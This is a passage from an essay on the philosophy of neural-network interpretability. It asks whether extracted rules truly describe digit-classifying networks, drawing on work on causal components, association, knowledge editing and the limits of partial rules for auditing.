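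The remaining objection, which several researchers have revived for deep networks, is that such a network merely implements a symbol system. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, replies that these networks have a different kind of structure. A symbol system can fill an "upper half" slot with either "loop" or "stem" without the slot affecting the content. Language models learn something similar, but their slots and contents are only partly independent. Millière argues that calling this a symbol system would make the term trivial. That seems right, though the evidence comes from transformers and may not apply to convolutional networks.

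If a digit network merely implemented rules, that would be the best possible outcome for someone who wants to check it, because the rules would describe exactly what the network does. It would disappoint only someone who wants a new theory of the mind. But the dilemma gives no reason to expect this outcome, because Fodor and Pylyshyn allow that networks may carry out some mental processes, most likely those that amount to statistical inference. Reading handwriting could well be one of them.

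### One cause behind many answers

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a condition that is stronger than conforming to rules but weaker than consulting them. It requires that, for a family of inputs with something in common, such as all images with an upper loop, a single component helps cause the network's answers to all of them. The parts machine meets this condition, but the album doesn't. Davies also required the inputs in a family to share a property that activates the component.

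Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would fail the second requirement. For example, a network's activations for "coffee" may differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two phrases may share no activation pattern. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar enough to lead to the same processing. This is sensible for handwriting, where no two loops produce exactly the same activations. But similarity alone is a weak requirement, because a program that stores every training image and copies the answer of the closest one also treats similar loops alike, even though it has no component for loops. The argument therefore depends mostly on finding the common cause.

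Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on language models. They edited the weights in one of a model's middle layers so that the model would say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model then usually also gave the new answer to differently worded questions, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. One would expect this if all the answers about the tower's location had depended on a single component.

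However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the original method had located the fact. Budding acknowledges that the method may not reliably find the common cause. Edits that add information can also create a common cause. Suppose we add a unit to the album that responds to every image of a 9 and changes the answer to 4. That one edit changes 180 answers that had no common cause before. Disabling an existing unit is a better test, because it can only reveal dependence that was already there.

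The clearest case among convolutional networks is the one with Casper's secret rule, where each of the rule's two alternatives depended on its own group of detectors. The subnetworks for "inside" and "touching" provide similar but patchier evidence.

### Learning by association

A third view is that deep learning is a refined form of association. Associationists hold that people and animals learn by gradually forming and adjusting links, as when Pavlov's dog came to expect food after hearing a bell. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) defends a modest version of this view. Gradient descent also learns through small corrections, and its success in training networks for vision, language and games undermines the old objection that associative learning is too weak for anything beyond simple pattern recognition.

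Rothschild says that associative training need not produce an associationist system, so a digit network may contain more than graded links between strokes and answers. The networks in the previous section support this, since they needed only small corrections to treat interchangeable features alike. Rothschild also notes that convolution goes beyond association, because the designers force the network to process every small area of an image in the same way. Associationism is therefore mainly a claim about how a network learns, and is compatible with the network becoming either an album or a parts machine.

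A network can predict well without having found the short rule behind its data. Rothschild's example is that deep networks trained on observations of physical systems do not recover Newton's laws.

Rules can be useful even when a network doesn't embody them. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's "Newtonian" account, in which rules describe an idealised subset of a network's behaviour. Similarly, Newton's laws are accurate for everyday objects even though a different physics underlies them. The paper contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, does embody the rules.

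A network that classifies digits might fit either account. It could classify every digit by its overall resemblance to training examples, in which case the rules would only summarize how it classifies neat handwriting. Or it could have a pathway for loops and stems that handles neat digits, and other units that handle the rest. Extracted rules could have perfect fidelity on neat digits in both cases.

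### Evidence that narrows the choice

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* against confusing information present in a network with information the network uses. For example, it might be easy to tell from a hidden layer whether a 7 has a crossbar, even if the crossbar never affects the answer. They cite a similar finding in people: many parts of the visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of this activity predicts how people will categorise the object.

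Showing that a component matters is different from showing what it does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird from singing normally, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Silencing disrupts other circuits that depend on the region, so the region seems more essential than it is. In language models, disabling a component can instead make it seem less important than it is, because later components partly compensate.

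A useful experiment should test a specific prediction. If a unit detects upper loops, disabling it should harm recognition of 9s and 8s but not of 6s and 1s. If recognition of every digit worsens equally, the unit probably does something else, or the intervention has disrupted the whole network.

It also helps to disable components both separately and together. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before it was time to move. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, much like an OR, so silencing only one side would have made that side look unimportant.

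Another kind of evidence is a description much shorter than the network. In the toy example, the album needs 180 entries for the 9s, while a description in terms of parts needs only 28 (12 loops, 15 stems and one rule for combining them). If a short description correctly predicts the network's answers to thousands of new images, it is unlikely to do so by luck.

A fair comparison must include any exceptions and the definitions of the parts, because recognising a part such as a loop may take most of the original network. The network with the secret rule does well by this standard, since one template and two limits predicted nearly all its answers.

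Even a short and accurate description might not correspond to anything inside the network. A simple law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but it doesn't describe any single molecule. The best evidence would be a short description that also predicts how the network behaves on new combinations and after we disable particular units. These units may vary from network to network. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. A rule might therefore hold for groups of units even if no single unit always has the same function.

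### What a partial set of rules can support

Nobody has a complete and readable set of rules for a large image network, but many practical checks don't need one:

| Task | Are partial rules enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fault | Yes | One confirmed bad rule is enough |
| Design test images | Yes | Each rule predicts the effect of a particular change |
| Decide which answers people should check | Often | A reliable rule can support some answers and leave the rest to people |
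| Show that the network ignores a feature | No | A missing rule might use it |
| Guarantee that a mistake never happens | No | A missing rule might allow it |
| Replace the network | No | The rules must answer for every image |

Budding describes a good example of finding a fault. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an accurate image classifier recognised horses by a watermark. The horse photographs in the training and test sets all had this watermark because both sets came from the same source, so accuracy on the test set did not reveal the fault. The single rule "watermark → horse" was enough to show that the classifier was unreliable, without rules for any other category.

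Partial rules could also help divide work between a network and people. In the first of Formica and colleagues' digit networks, the rules had an average precision of 99.6% and an average recall of 60.3%. On 10,000 digits spread evenly over the classes, about 6,050 would satisfy the rule for some digit, and about 24 of those would be wrong. People could check the remaining 3,950 or so. This works only if the new digits resemble the ones used to measure precision.

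A guarantee requires more, but it doesn't always require a rule for every answer. To prove that a network never classifies blank paper as a 9, we would need to account for every way it can reach the answer 9, but not for how it separates 3s from 5s. A proved rule can also provide a guarantee for the images that meet its conditions, even if it doesn't apply to others.

### Rules that hold only on typical digits

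High overall fidelity can hide serious failures on unusual images. Suppose one digit in 1,000 is smudged, and the extracted rules agree with the network on 99.9% of clean digits but only half of the smudged ones. Overall fidelity is

0.999 × 99.9% + 0.001 × 50% = 99.85%.

If the rules agreed with the network on every smudged digit, fidelity would be 99.90%. In a test with 10,000 digits, the difference is about five images, which is easy to overlook. But if a dirty scanner smudges half the digits, fidelity falls to about 75%.

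A forger could search for digits on which the network and the rules disagree instead of choosing at random, and may need only one. The slightly altered images in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's experiment show that such digits exist.

Readable rules can make a mismatch with the network more dangerous by giving people false confidence. An inspector might prove that the rules never classify blank paper as a 9. But the proof covers only the rules, and the network could still make that mistake on any image where the two disagree. Using the rules in place of the network would make the proof apply to the system in use, but the rules would need to be accurate enough to do the job.

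Physicists know roughly when Newton's laws stop being accurate, but extracted rules usually come without stated limits. Researchers could at least measure the rules' fidelity separately on bold, faint, smudged and rotated digits, and on images that aren't digits. People could then rely on the rules only for the kinds of image where fidelity was high, though they still wouldn't know how the rules perform on kinds that nobody thought to test.
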